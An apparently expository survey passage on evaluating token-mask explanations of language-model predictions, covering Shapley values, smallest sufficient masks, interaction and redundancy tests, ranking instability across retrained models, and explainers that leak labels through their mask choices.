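Word F1 measures how well the selected words match the annotators' words. Span F1 counts an annotated passage as found only if it shares with a selected span more than half of the words the two cover together. If an annotator marked "dull and boring", the mask {dull, boring} would have a word F1 of 0.8 but a span F1 of 0, because each selected word is a separate span that covers only a third of the passage. Methods built to select phrases therefore have an advantage on span F1.

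MaRC agrees best with the annotators, but Shapley values score better on both measures of faithfulness, by a wide margin on comprehensiveness. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute this to how they estimate Shapley values. They add words to an empty text in random order and record how the output changes, which is very similar to how the metrics work. That makes the scores less surprising, but not wrong. If the question is which words change this model's output when we remove them, a method that measures exactly that should score best. The gap of −0.015 means that the words selected by Shapley values gave the correct label a slightly higher average probability than the full text did.

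The rows with missing terms show the tradeoff between contiguity and faithfulness. Removing the smoothness term raises comprehensiveness from 0.518 to 0.535 but lowers span F1 from 0.163 to 0.091. It also makes the sufficiency gap slightly worse, so smoothness may help the optimiser avoid poor solutions. Smoothness seems to greatly improve agreement on passages with only a small loss of faithfulness, though these results come from one dataset and one model.

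Leaving out the complement term hurts far more here than in AML, lowering comprehensiveness from 0.518 to 0.304. A long review usually repeats its verdict many times. Without the complement term, the optimiser can stop once it finds enough evidence, leaving the repetitions in the complement. Short emotional messages contain less repetition, which may be why AML needed the term less. AML could also compensate by adjusting its other weights.

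None of these scores measures conciseness, even though MaRC's objective includes a size term. The two faithfulness scores are averages over the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of words, so they use only MaRC's ranking. For word F1 and span F1, a separate regression model predicted what share of the words each method should select. The human annotations cover 31.4% of the words on average, so a method that selected three decisive words would score badly. Barkan and colleagues likewise compute their main sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores at a fixed 20% of the tokens. MaRC's results were poor without its size term, which suggests that the size terms may well improve the rankings, but the published scores don't show how short either method's own masks are.

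### When the shortest mask misleads

Even a perfect search for the smallest sufficient mask is subject to hindsight bias. In De Cao and colleagues' digit-counting task, such a search keeps a single 8, although the network counted every 8 and every 1. Adding a complement term to the objective wouldn't make the search keep the 1s, because hiding only the 8s is enough to change the answer.

Their question-answering example shows how the mistake arises in a real model. The question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage mentions the training grounds and hotels of two teams. Exact search keeps essentially only the answer and discards even the question. The model then selects the answer because no other text is left. With the full passage, the model had to use the question to rule out the other team's training ground. Hiding the other words made the task easier, so the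 model's success without them doesn't show that it didn't use them when they were present.

To test whether DiffMask avoids this hindsight bias, De Cao and colleagues needed to know what the digit-counting network used. They built the network in two stages. The first combines each digit with the query, which names the two digits to compare, and produces a hidden state of two numbers. The second reads these hidden states in order and gives the answer. They plotted the hidden states and found that a straight line could separate the digits in the query from the rest. They concluded that the first stage filters the digits and the second counts them. The correct attribution to the hidden states would therefore give equal credit to every digit named in the query and none to the others.

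They measured how far each method was from this ground truth with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for a perfect match to a maximum of 0.69. If three digits deserve equal credit and a method gives all the credit to one, the divergence is 0.32. The average divergence was 0.27 for both exact search and integrated gradients, 0.24 and 0.18 for two methods that add noise to the input, and 0.00 for DiffMask.

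The test probably favours DiffMask. DiffMask's developers designed the network so that the first stage could not count, which they say helped them define the ground truth. They also wrote their own versions of the rival methods. DiffMask decides whether to keep a hidden state by feeding it to a small classifier, and this network's hidden states are very easy to classify. Exact search looks for the smallest input that is sufficient for the prediction, while the ground truth marks the inputs the network uses. A single 8 is sufficient, so exact search's result of 0.27 reflects that difference rather than a failure to find the smallest mask.

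However, the test's main point doesn't depend on DiffMask, because the network's accuracy alone shows that it used both digits. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the smallest sufficient mask can omit what the model used. It is much weaker evidence that DiffMask finds what a large language model used, because the relevant hidden states may not be as clearly separated in a large model.

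DiffMask can also keep too little of the input. When De Cao and colleagues switched off amortisation while explaining their BERT sentiment classifier, the method masked every hidden state at every layer. It had learned a replacement vector that produced the right prediction for that one example. An empty mask that preserves the output would score perfectly on conciseness and sufficiency, but here the prediction came from the replacement vector. Measuring f(∅) with the same vector reveals this.

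### Shortening prompts for large models

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) searched for short versions of a prompt on six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt contained a 1,749-character worked example that showed how to turn a request for a Python function into numbered constraints and a logical formula. They shortened this example with delta debugging, a technique programmers use to isolate the cause of a bug. The algorithm splits the text into parts, tries each part alone, and then tries the text without each part. If a shorter version still works, the search continues from that version. If none does, the algorithm splits the text more finely. It stops when the result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining unit would make it fail.

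A shortened version of the example counted as working if the model produced the same formulas as with the full example on two test inputs, and did so again in a repeat run. Over 12 runs, with each model at two temperature settings, the search cut an average of 65.3% of the characters, with a range of 38.4% to 87.3%. It most often removed prose and notes on how successive requests were related, and more often kept labels such as "P1" and the constraints themselves.

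Alfageeh and colleagues' claim that the output is fully preserved holds only for the checks made during the search. When they generated ten new responses with each shortened prompt, four of the six models matched the original output every time at temperature 0, where sampling adds no randomness, and three did at temperature 0.5. A search that tries many versions and keeps those that pass will sometimes keep one that passed by luck, so an evaluator should test the final mask again, preferably on fresh samples.

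The shortest prompts also worked worst on other models. Llama-3.3-70B's version at temperature 0 had about 29 tokens, and the other five models averaged less than 50% accuracy with it. Gemma-2-9B's version had about 90 tokens and averaged 96.7%. Poor transfer is a problem for someone who wants one short prompt for several models. A mask only has to describe the model it came from, so poor transfer is not in itself a fault in an explanation. But it suggests that Llama-3.3-70B filled in much of what the search had cut, so the cut text may still have guided the output when present.

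The 65.3% comes from one worked example and two test inputs, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how much of a typical prompt is redundant. It also reflects only the point where each search stopped, and doesn't show whether the output deteriorates gradually or suddenly as the prompt gets shorter.

### Faithfulness at every size

Comparing masks of different sizes at one point each can reverse the true order of two methods. Suppose method A ranks the words "dull", "plot", "boring" and reports only the first, while method B ranks them "plot", "dull", "boring" and reports all three. A's mask has a sufficiency gap of 0.05 and a comprehensiveness of 0.05, and B's has 0 and 0.45. B looks more faithful, but only because it selected more words:

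| Number of words | A: gap | A: comprehensiveness | B: gap | B: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

A is at least as good as B at every mask size. An evaluator should therefore plot both measures against the number of selected tokens, with random masks of the same sizes for comparison. If the curves of two methods cross, the better method depends on how long an explanation the user will accept, so no single score can determine which is better.

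Methods that rank tokens provide such a curve directly. Methods that produce one mask have to run again with different size penalties, which is slow for MaRC, at two to three minutes per text. Changing the penalty can also skip some sizes. In the running example, the best mask under the objective that includes comprehensiveness goes from two words to none as the penalty increases, so varying the penalty would not show how the best one-word mask performs.

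Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, avoid the charge by fixing the size instead. Their method masks internal parts of a model, such as neurons and attention heads, rather than input tokens. Each part has a score s_i, and at every training step the method picks a size k at random and sets the mask values to

λ_i = sigmoid(s_i + c), with c chosen so that the mask values add up to k

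The new method then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's output at that size, k. Because k changes at each step, training produces one ranking that has to work at all sizes. Earlier mask-learning methods with a fixed penalty did well on larger selections but poorly on small ones. Training them separately for many sizes improved their results but took about 50 times as much computation, and they still did worse than the new method.

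The idea should carry over to tokens, but these experiments don't test that, and they use one learned ranking for a whole task rather than one for each input. A ranking also forces each selection to contain all the smaller ones. This may suit text poorly, because the best single word isn't always in the best pair. If "not" and "dull" only work together, they can be the best pair even though another word is the best on its own. Arora and colleagues found that the older methods selected nearly nested sets of model parts when trained at different sizes, but words may behave differently.

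Arora and colleagues also show that summarising the faithfulness curve again requires deciding how much size should matter. The benchmark they use takes the area under the curve from 0.1% to 100% of the model's parts. Half of that range lies above 50%, where the selection is too large to explain much, and a random ranking earns about 0.25 there because faithfulness rises to 1 once every part is included. They therefore add a measure called compactness, which averages accuracy over the logarithm of the size, so that selections above 50% count for 10% of the result and those between 0.1% and 1% count for a third. Their method was ahead of integrated gradients on the ordinary area for all types of model parts, but integrated gradients matched or beat it on compactness for some types. Picking small sizes more often during training put their method ahead on compactness too, but lowered its ordinary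 area somewhat.

For text, a more direct summary is the smallest number of tokens at which the sufficiency gap falls within a stated tolerance and stays there as more tokens are restored. In the running example, method A needs one word and method B needs two at a tolerance of 0.1, and both need three at 0.01.

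## Testing masks on correlated and redundant tokens

In the running example, "dull" or "boring" alone raises the probability of "negative" from 0.50 to 0.90, but both together raise it only to 0.95. Each word's contribution therefore depends on whether the other is present, and methods that score one word at a time handle this in different ways. Papers often use "correlated", "redundant" and "interacting" interchangeably for such words, but these are different properties and need different tests.

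### Correlation, redundancy and interaction

Correlated tokens can be found by counting which words occur together in the data, but finding redundant tokens requires running the model. Tokens are redundant if the model needs only one of them to make its prediction. Neither property implies the other. Reviewers who write "dull" may often also write "boring", while a classifier responds only to "dull". "Unwatchable" and "soporific" may almost never appear in the same review, but if a review did contain both, either might be enough for the classifier's prediction.

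Tokens can also matter only in combination. Suppose that a classifier receives "The plot was not good" and that only "not" and "good" affect its output. The probabilities of "negative" for the two pairs are:

| Words the mask keeps | "dull" and "boring" | "not" and "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the first | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Only the second | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.90 |

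One number distinguishes the two cases, the effect of the pair minus the separate effects of its members:

I = f({a, b}) − f({a}) − f({b}) + f(∅)

The interaction between two words is negative when they overlap, positive when they reinforce each other, and zero when their effects simply add up. It is −0.35 for "dull" and "boring" and +0.80 for "not" and "good". *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* computes the same quantity for sets of any size by adding and subtracting the model's outputs for all subsets. Its example is "green hand", which means a beginner only when both words are present.

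I depends on whether the target output is a probability or its log-odds. If two words each add 2 to the log-odds of a label, I is zero in log-odds. In probabilities, the output is 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either one, and 0.98 with both, so I is −0.28. The words look redundant only because a probability cannot exceed 1. "Dull" and "boring" overlap on both scales, with an interaction of −1.45 in log-odds.

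### Three answers for the same two words

Leave-one-out gives "dull" and "boring" scores of 0.05 each. With a tolerance of 0.1, the smallest sufficient mask is {dull} or {boring}, and the search returns whichever it finds first. The Shapley value of each adjective is 0.225.

Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, state the Shapley value of token i as

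φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and n is the number of tokens. The factorials give the share of orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. In half of all orderings "dull" comes before "boring" and adds 0.40. In the other half it comes after and adds 0.05. The average is 0.225. The same holds for "boring", the other four words get 0, and the scores add up to the full 0.45.

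Each answer is correct for a different question. If a reviewer wants to know how much the output would change if she deleted only "dull", the answer is 0.05, but low scores for both words don't mean that neither matters. If she wants the shortest excerpt that would get the same verdict, {dull} is correct, but it gives no information about "boring". Shapley values divide the 0.45 between the words, giving each 0.225, although removing either word alone from the full review never changes the output by that amount.

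Shapley values also fail to show that the words are redundant. If the classifier gave 0.725 for either adjective alone, their effects would simply add up, but each adjective would still score 0.225. The problem is worse for "not good". "Good" lowers the output by 0.40 when it comes first and raises it by 0.40 when it follows "not", so its Shapley value is 0, and "not" gets the whole 0.40. Selecting words by Shapley value would leave out "good", and the output would fall back to 0.50. The smallest sufficient mask, {not, good}, is the better explanation here.

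### Reporting every sufficient subset

An evaluator can report both {dull} and {boring} instead of choosing between them. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) set a threshold τ for the output and look for a collection of subsets that share no tokens. Each subset must reach τ on its own, no smaller part of it may reach τ, and the tokens outside these subsets must fall short of τ.

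Checking all subsets would take too long, so their search works backwards. It hides the token whose removal lowers the output least, then the next, until all tokens are hidden. It then restores tokens in reverse order until the output reaches τ. The restored tokens form the first subset. The search hides them permanently and starts again with the rest.

With τ = 0.85, the search on the running example hides the four irrelevant words first, then one adjective, say "boring", and finally "dull". Restoring "dull" gives 0.90, so the first subset is {dull}. The next round finds {boring}. The remaining words give only 0.50, so the search ends. For "The plot was not good", the search hides "good" before "not", because "not" alone keeps the output at 0.50, while "good" alone would lower it to 0.10. Restoring "not" does not reach the threshold, so the search also restores "good" and returns the single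 subset {not, good}. The search therefore puts redundant words in separate subsets and groups words that only work together. Carter and colleagues found three separate sufficient subsets for a positive aroma prediction on one beer review.

The result depends on the threshold. With τ = 0.92, neither adjective is enough alone, and the search returns only {dull, boring}. The rule against shared tokens keeps the list short but excludes some alternatives. In "Tastes good, refreshing", Camburu and colleagues' rule-based model needs "Tastes" and either "good" or "refreshing". If the search finds {Tastes, good} first, it can't reuse "Tastes", so it stops without returning {Tastes, refreshing}, which works equally well.

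Carter and colleagues' method also guarantees only that no single token can be dropped from a subset, which is the weakest sense of "minimal". The number of model runs grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 100 tokens takes 5,050 runs for the first subset alone. For a large model, it may be more practical to search over sentences.

### Replacing a correlated token

The outputs so far assume that the replacement for a hidden word doesn't depend on the words that remain. The alternative is to draw it from the words that could plausibly appear there, given the rest of the text. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the two versions of f(S) as

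independent: E[f(x) | do(S)]

conditional: E[f(x) | S]

Both are averages over possible values of the hidden features. The "do" in the first means that the evaluator sets the features in S directly, which breaks their link with the hidden features.

Take a classifier that responds only to "dull", with an output of 0.90 when the word is present and 0.50 when it isn't. Hide "dull" in "The plot was dull and boring" and keep "boring". With an independent replacement, such as a random word, the output is 0.50. Now suppose that in the training reviews, half of the words that appear before "and boring" are "dull". A conditional replacement then restores "dull" half the time, and the average output is 0.70. If "dull" is otherwise rare, so that f(∅) stays near 0.50, the scores are:

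| Replacement | Shapley value of "dull" | Shapley value of "boring" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.40 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Conditional replacement assigns importance to "boring", a word this classifier does not use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues show the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional replacement still assigned it importance because it correlates with the inputs.

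Independent replacement has the opposite fault of testing the model on inputs that never occur. In an example from Miglani and colleagues, a prompt begins "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL", and replacing only the city with "Seattle" puts Seattle in Florida. Sarpong and Commey summarise a dispute among statisticians over the two methods. Janzing and co-workers argue that conditional replacement confuses association with causation, and recommend independent replacement for almost all uses. Aas and co-workers object that independent replacement can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features.

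Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that independent replacement suits explanations meant to be true to the model, while conditional replacement suits those meant to be true to the data. Crediting an unused feature can be useful, for example when a model leaves out a sensitive attribute but uses others that serve as proxies for it.

They tested independent and conditional replacement on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features with each method, and reset the top-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the rankings from independent replacement. In the second, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use only a few genes from each correlated group. The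 rankings from conditional replacement recovered more of the 40 genes.

Each task measures what its winning method was built for. Resetting one feature while leaving the others alone is an independent replacement, and the gene task is about biology rather than the model. The experiments illustrate the distinction well but can't show that one kind of replacement is better in general.

Faithfulness concerns the model's behaviour, which is a reason to prefer independent replacement when evaluating a mask for it. Conditional replacement is also hard to carry out. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that the conditional expectations it requires are difficult to estimate, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, found the resulting scores highly sensitive to sparse data. Text is an extreme case, since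 most long passages occur only once. An evaluator would need a second language model to propose replacements, and that model's biases would then affect the explanation.

With some models, the evaluator doesn't fully control how a masked token is replaced. BERT may guess a masked "dull" from "boring", so a mask token can act much like a conditional replacement. A high score for "boring" could then be correct for the masked text but misrepresent how the model processes the full sentence.

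### Grouping tokens

Another way to handle correlated tokens is to hide them together. Captum, a software library described by Miglani and colleagues, lets users define groups of tokens that get a single score. They suggest grouping a city with its state, or a name with its pronoun. Replacing "Palm Coast, FL" as a whole with "Seattle, WA" also avoids the impossible address. In the running example, leave-one-out gives the group {dull, boring} a score of 0.45, which is the whole drop.

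However, the user has to choose the groups in advance, and a group's score doesn't show which of its tokens contribute to it. The group {plot, dull, boring} also scores 0.45, although "plot" contributes nothing.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*, learn the groups from the model's behaviour. Their method, GMASK, explains classifiers that compare two sentences, for instance to decide whether one contradicts the other. Each word j has a probability φ_j(g) of belonging to group g, and each group has a probability ψ(g) of being the only group that stays in the input. A word's score is its probability of staying:

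θ_j = Σ_g φ_j(g) · ψ(g)

For each sentence pair, the optimiser adjusts these probabilities so that the kept group reproduces the original prediction. One extra term in the objective spreads each sentence's words evenly over the groups, and another concentrates ψ on a few groups. To save time, a simpler method, which masks words individually, first reduces the two sentences to ten words.

"Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks" compared GMASK with four other methods by deleting up to ten top-ranked words. On BERT, GMASK had the highest AOPC on all four datasets. Its largest lead was on Quora question pairs, where it scored 0.309 against 0.232 for masking words individually. On an older attention model, it led on only two datasets, by at most 0.007. GMASK took about 43 seconds per sentence pair on BERT, compared with 0.6 seconds for individual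 masks.

One example in the GMASK paper pairs "a man playing an electric guitar on stage" with "a man playing banjo on the floor". The older model correctly labelled the pair a contradiction. GMASK's top four words included both "guitar" and "banjo", while the top four from individual masks included "man" and "a".

These results support GMASK's word scores more than its groups. The AOPC uses only the ranking by θ, so incorrect groups would not directly affect it. The term that spreads words evenly also pushes every group to contain words from both sentences, whether or not the model compares those words. Finding "guitar" and "banjo" in one group is therefore weak evidence that the model relates them. Measuring the four outputs in the formula for I would directly test whether it does. GMASK's objective also rewards only sufficiency, so it does not encourage grouping redundant words together.

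### Searching for interactions

A 300-word review has 44,850 pairs of words and about 4.5 million triples, too many to test one by one on a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) train a small model to imitate the large one and search the small one instead.

Their method hides random sets of words and records the language model's output for each. It then trains gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the output from the list of kept words. Finally, it extracts the effect of each set of words T from the trees as a Fourier coefficient:

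F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ_S (−1)^|S ∩ T| · f(S)

If a pair of tokens isn't part of a larger interaction, F is a quarter of I. F is −0.0875 for "dull" and "boring" and +0.20 for "not" and "good". About 200 coefficients were enough to predict the output as well as the full set of trees did.

In 20 examples of sentiment classification and image captioning, Butler and colleagues found that when a set of features had one of the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the sets made by removing one feature did too. Trees therefore suit this task, because they can find the strong single words first and then build up to the combinations. The method does worse when a combination matters but its parts have no effect of their own.

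They tested it on film reviews with DistilBERT, on two question-answering datasets with 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and on image captions. For each input, they predicted the outputs for 1,000 new random masks and measured the fit by R². On average, the method fit about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a linear model that gives each word one weight and ignores interactions. The method matched SPEX, an earlier interaction method, with about a tenth of the model runs.

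R² on random masks is of limited use for judging short explanations. If every subset of a 300-word text is equally likely to be kept, about 95% of the masks keep between 44% and 56% of the words. A good fit on those masks is weak evidence of a good fit on masks that keep or remove only five words. The second test of ProxySPEX is more relevant because it removed the features that each method ranked as most influential. Removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than removing LASSO's. ProxySPEX still needs many model runs, about 20,000 for a 300-word text in the largest setting tested.

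Interactions can also be unstable. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* made trivial changes to the prompt around a multiple-choice question, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". In its example cases where the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strongest interactions still changed sign, more than doubled or shrank by more than half. The paper interprets this as hidden instability in the model's reasoning, but some of it may come from how interactions are calculated. An interaction among eight words adds and subtracts 256 outputs, most of them for texts with many words masked, so small changes in many outputs can add up to a large change in the interaction.

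The strongest 3% to 5% of the interactions came close to reproducing the model's output on every masked input. The paper also cites a theorem that all the interactions together reproduce these outputs exactly. The theorem is true of any function, because there are as many interactions as masks, so it is not informative about this model.

### Tests for redundancy

The easiest way to test a method on redundant tokens is to create some. Suppose a model outputs 0.90 for "The plot was dull" and 0.50 without "dull". The evaluator changes the sentence to "The plot was dull, dull" and checks that the output is still about 0.90, because repetition can add emphasis. If either copy is enough to maintain that output, leave-one-out gives each copy a score of 0, although it gave the single word 0.40. Shapley values give each copy 0.20, and the smallest sufficient mask contains one copy. These results aren't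 errors, but they show which methods make a word look less important just because the writer repeated it.

Merging redundant tokens is the same test in reverse. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, give a formal version for numerical features, such as a temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. They model a nearly redundant feature as

x_j = α·x_i + √(1 − α²)·Z

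where Z is independent noise and α approaches 1. They then compare two explanations. For the first, they explain the full input and delete feature j's score. For the second, they remove feature j from the input, let feature i absorb what it carried, and explain the result. The distance between the two explanations should vanish as α approaches 1. To turn it into a score, they use

ERI = 1/(1 + Δ)

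where ERI stands for Explanation Reliability Index and Δ is the expected distance. The version for redundancy is ERI-R, and a score of 1 means that merging changed nothing.

Text has no α to adjust, so an evaluator must adapt the test, for instance by deleting "and boring" from the running example. If the shortened review gets 0.90, and 0.50 without "dull", the results are:

| Method | Score of "dull" before | Score after | ERI-R |
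|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Shapley value | 0.225 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Smallest sufficient mask, if it chose "dull" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest sufficient mask, if it chose "boring" | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The smallest sufficient mask gets either the best or the worst result, depending on an arbitrary choice. Shapley values score lower because the definition discards the credit that went to "boring". If the evaluator adds the two scores instead, the comparison is between 0.45 and 0.40, and ERI-R rises to 0.95. Adding seems fairer for methods that divide credit.

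The index also depends on units. Expressing the same Shapley values in percentage points increases the distance from 0.175 to 17.5 and lowers ERI-R from 0.85 to 0.05, so scores need a common scale before methods are compared. A method that gave every token the same score for every input would also get a perfect 1. Sengupta and colleagues therefore present the index as a complement to measures of faithfulness. The methods that scored best in their tests included mutual information and a similar measure of statistical dependence, which they describe as baselines that don't explain individual predictions. The datasets they highlight contain brain signals, body movements, electricity demand and images, but no text.

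Changing the search order tests whether a different mask could have been chosen. The evaluator runs the same method from left to right, from right to left and in several random orders, then compares the masks that reach the required output. Words that appear in every mask are probably necessary at that threshold, while words that replace each other are redundant. For "Tastes good, refreshing", every mask would contain "Tastes" and either "good" or "refreshing". For an optimiser, the evaluator varies the random starting point instead. If one mask has a clearly larger sufficiency gap than the others, the search that produced it has failed, and the difference isn't evidence of redundancy.

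Testing pairs can miss redundancy among three or more words, so it also makes sense to hide all the suspected words at once. If a review also contained "tedious", and any one of the three adjectives were enough for the prediction, removing any two would barely change the output. Computing I by removing words from the full text would then give about zero for every pair.

### Rankings across retrained models

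Retraining tests whether an explanation holds beyond one model. Two training runs on the same data can produce equally accurate classifiers, one of which relies more on "dull" and the other on "boring". Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, argue that no ranking of features can then meet three requirements:

- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that model's importance score for it is higher.
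- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties.

To prove this, suppose model A gives "dull" the higher score and model B gives "boring" the higher score. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say "dull". Because the ranking is stable, it also applies to B. But a ranking faithful to B must put "boring" first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts "boring" first instead, the same argument works with A and B swapped.

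The proof is valid, but it doesn't establish how often such pairs of models exist. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, most of them tables of numbers. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair of features changed order in more than 10% of the models. But in a dataset of 32,581 loans, no correlated pair was unstable, because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more. The paper's subtitle is therefore too broad. It states the impossibility for collinear (strongly correlated) features in general, but the features must also be about equally important.

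They propose averaging the importance scores over many models, for example 25, and reporting a tie where the average doesn't separate two features. These ties make the ranking incomplete. The averaged scores also describe what models trained on this data tend to learn, rather than what one of them learned.

They also ran a small test on tokens, using ten variants of DistilBERT made by adding random noise to its attention weights. They ranked the tokens of ten sentences by how much attention each received. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% were unstable, meaning that they changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. The pair "not" and "bad" changed order in 40%. When they instead fine-tuned the model on film reviews with five random seeds, 14.5% of pairs were unstable, and training for three times as long did not change that share.

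The lower figure, 14.5%, is more relevant to real training runs. Caraker and colleagues estimate that the noise changed the weights by about 0.02, while fine-tuning changed them by about 0.001. The theorem also requires models that perform about equally well, and adding noise doesn't guarantee that, although they describe the noisy variants as representing the full set of equally good models. Even 14.5% is uncertain, because with five models a single disagreement puts a pair above the 10% line. No whole number of pairs out of 59 gives 14.5%, so the two percentages apparently come from different sets of pairs.

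The test also has no comparison group of unrelated tokens, so it can't show that correlation caused the changes. And it measures attention, which may differ from the effect of hiding a token. Caraker and colleagues call the result preliminary and don't claim that their theorem covers it.

The theorem doesn't limit masks that explain one fixed model, because its stability requirement concerns other models. The mask {dull, boring} can be faithful to a classifier even if a retrained copy behaves differently, and a hard mask can include both words without ranking them. A strict size limit brings back part of the problem, because a one-word mask can include only one of them. If the model treats the two words equally, reporting the tie is more accurate. Anyone who wants to use the mask as evidence about the next version of the classifier has to recompute it on that version.

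## Detecting masks that encode the answer and scores that can be inflated

An explainer can encode its own prediction in its choice of tokens, even when those tokens are not evidence for the prediction. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an explainer that selects only a full stop from each film review it classifies as positive and only a comma from each one it classifies as negative. A second network could then predict the sentiment almost perfectly from the punctuation alone, although the explainer needed the full review to classify it.

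This is encoding, where the mask's choice of words carries information about the label beyond what those words mean. Testing the mask on the original classifier would expose this crude version, because a lone comma should leave the output near f(∅) and produce a large sufficiency gap. Encoding is harder to notice when the model that receives the masked text has learned the code, and some explainers train such a model.

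### Explainers that learn a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train two networks together. A selector receives the full input and chooses features, and a predictor receives only those features and predicts the label. Training maximises the average of

log q(y | masked input) − λ · (number of selected features)

where q is the probability that the predictor gives the correct label y, and λ is the charge for each feature. Nothing in this objective requires the selected features to be evidence. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the full input determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. A 100-token review has 100 positions for that one token, far more than a code for two labels needs.

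They demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits. L2X, a method of this type, selected a single pixel per image, and its predictor still classified 96.0% of the images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image.

Joint training can also hide features that determine which other features matter. In a medical example from the same paper, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient's risk of death. An explainer that selects the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others reveals the blood result through its choice, so it can omit the blood test. On artificial data with such a feature, three jointly trained methods selected that feature in only 24% to 62% of cases.

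Explainers that test their masks on the original, fixed model, such as DiffMask and AML, are less vulnerable to masks that encode the answer because that model was never trained to decode them. But a learned replacement vector can still leak the answer, as happened when DiffMask returned an empty mask.

### Separating the words from the positions

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, split the information in a masked input into parts:

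I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

C is the label, M is the mask and x′ is the input after masking. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The left side limits how well any model can predict the label from the masked input. On the right, the first term is the information about the label that the feature values add once the mask is known. The second is the information the mask provides by itself, and the third subtracts the part of that information that cannot be recovered from the masked input.

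For example, suppose every review has the form "The plot was … and the cast was …" and half are negative, so the label carries one bit of information. An explainer keeps the first "was" in negative reviews and the second "was" in positive ones.

| Removal method | From the words | From the mask | Not recoverable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deletion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

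When mask tokens replace the removed words, the position of "was" is still visible, and a network can learn to predict the label from it perfectly. Deleting the words leaves only "was" in both cases, so its position no longer reveals the label. Deletion doesn't prevent the full stop and comma from encoding the label, because the tokens themselves differ.

Rong and colleagues tested how much masks reveal about an image's class on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on masks from common attribution methods, without any pixel values, and it classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with about 85% for full images. Another network could identify almost without error which pixels had been replaced with a constant value, so this replacement removed very little of the mask's information.

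They then filled each gap with a noisy average of the neighbouring pixels, which made the masks harder to recover and the evaluation more consistent. In tests with retraining, they ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. With the constant filler, the two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With the new filler, the correlation was 0.61.

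The 80% is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the attribution methods encode anything improperly. Accurate masks can also reveal the label through the positions they select. An accurate mask of a horse, for example, is shaped like a horse. In text, if negative reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end, accurate masks will select words at the end of negative reviews.

### A selector without leakage

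*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) defines two ways in which a selection can reveal too much. Label leakage occurs if, given the selected features' values, knowing that the selector chose those features changes the probability of the label. Feature leakage occurs if that knowledge changes the probabilities of the hidden features' values.

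In one example, two independent features are each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. The selector shows the first feature if both are 1, the second if exactly one is 1, and nothing if both are 0. Anyone who knows this rule can always work out the label and both features, even though the selector hides 62.5% of the values.

They prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage exactly when

P(mask | x) = P(mask | x′)

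for any two inputs x and x′ that agree on the features the mask selects. In other words, changing the hidden words must not affect the probability of selecting this mask.

This condition is very strict. Suppose a search for the smallest sufficient mask returns {dull} for "The plot was dull and boring". Changing only the hidden words can give "It was never dull or boring", for which a sensible search would no longer return {dull} alone. The original mask therefore revealed that "dull" didn't follow "never". Almost any method that uses the full text to choose its mask will fail this condition, and Oosterhuis and colleagues found no existing method that meets it.

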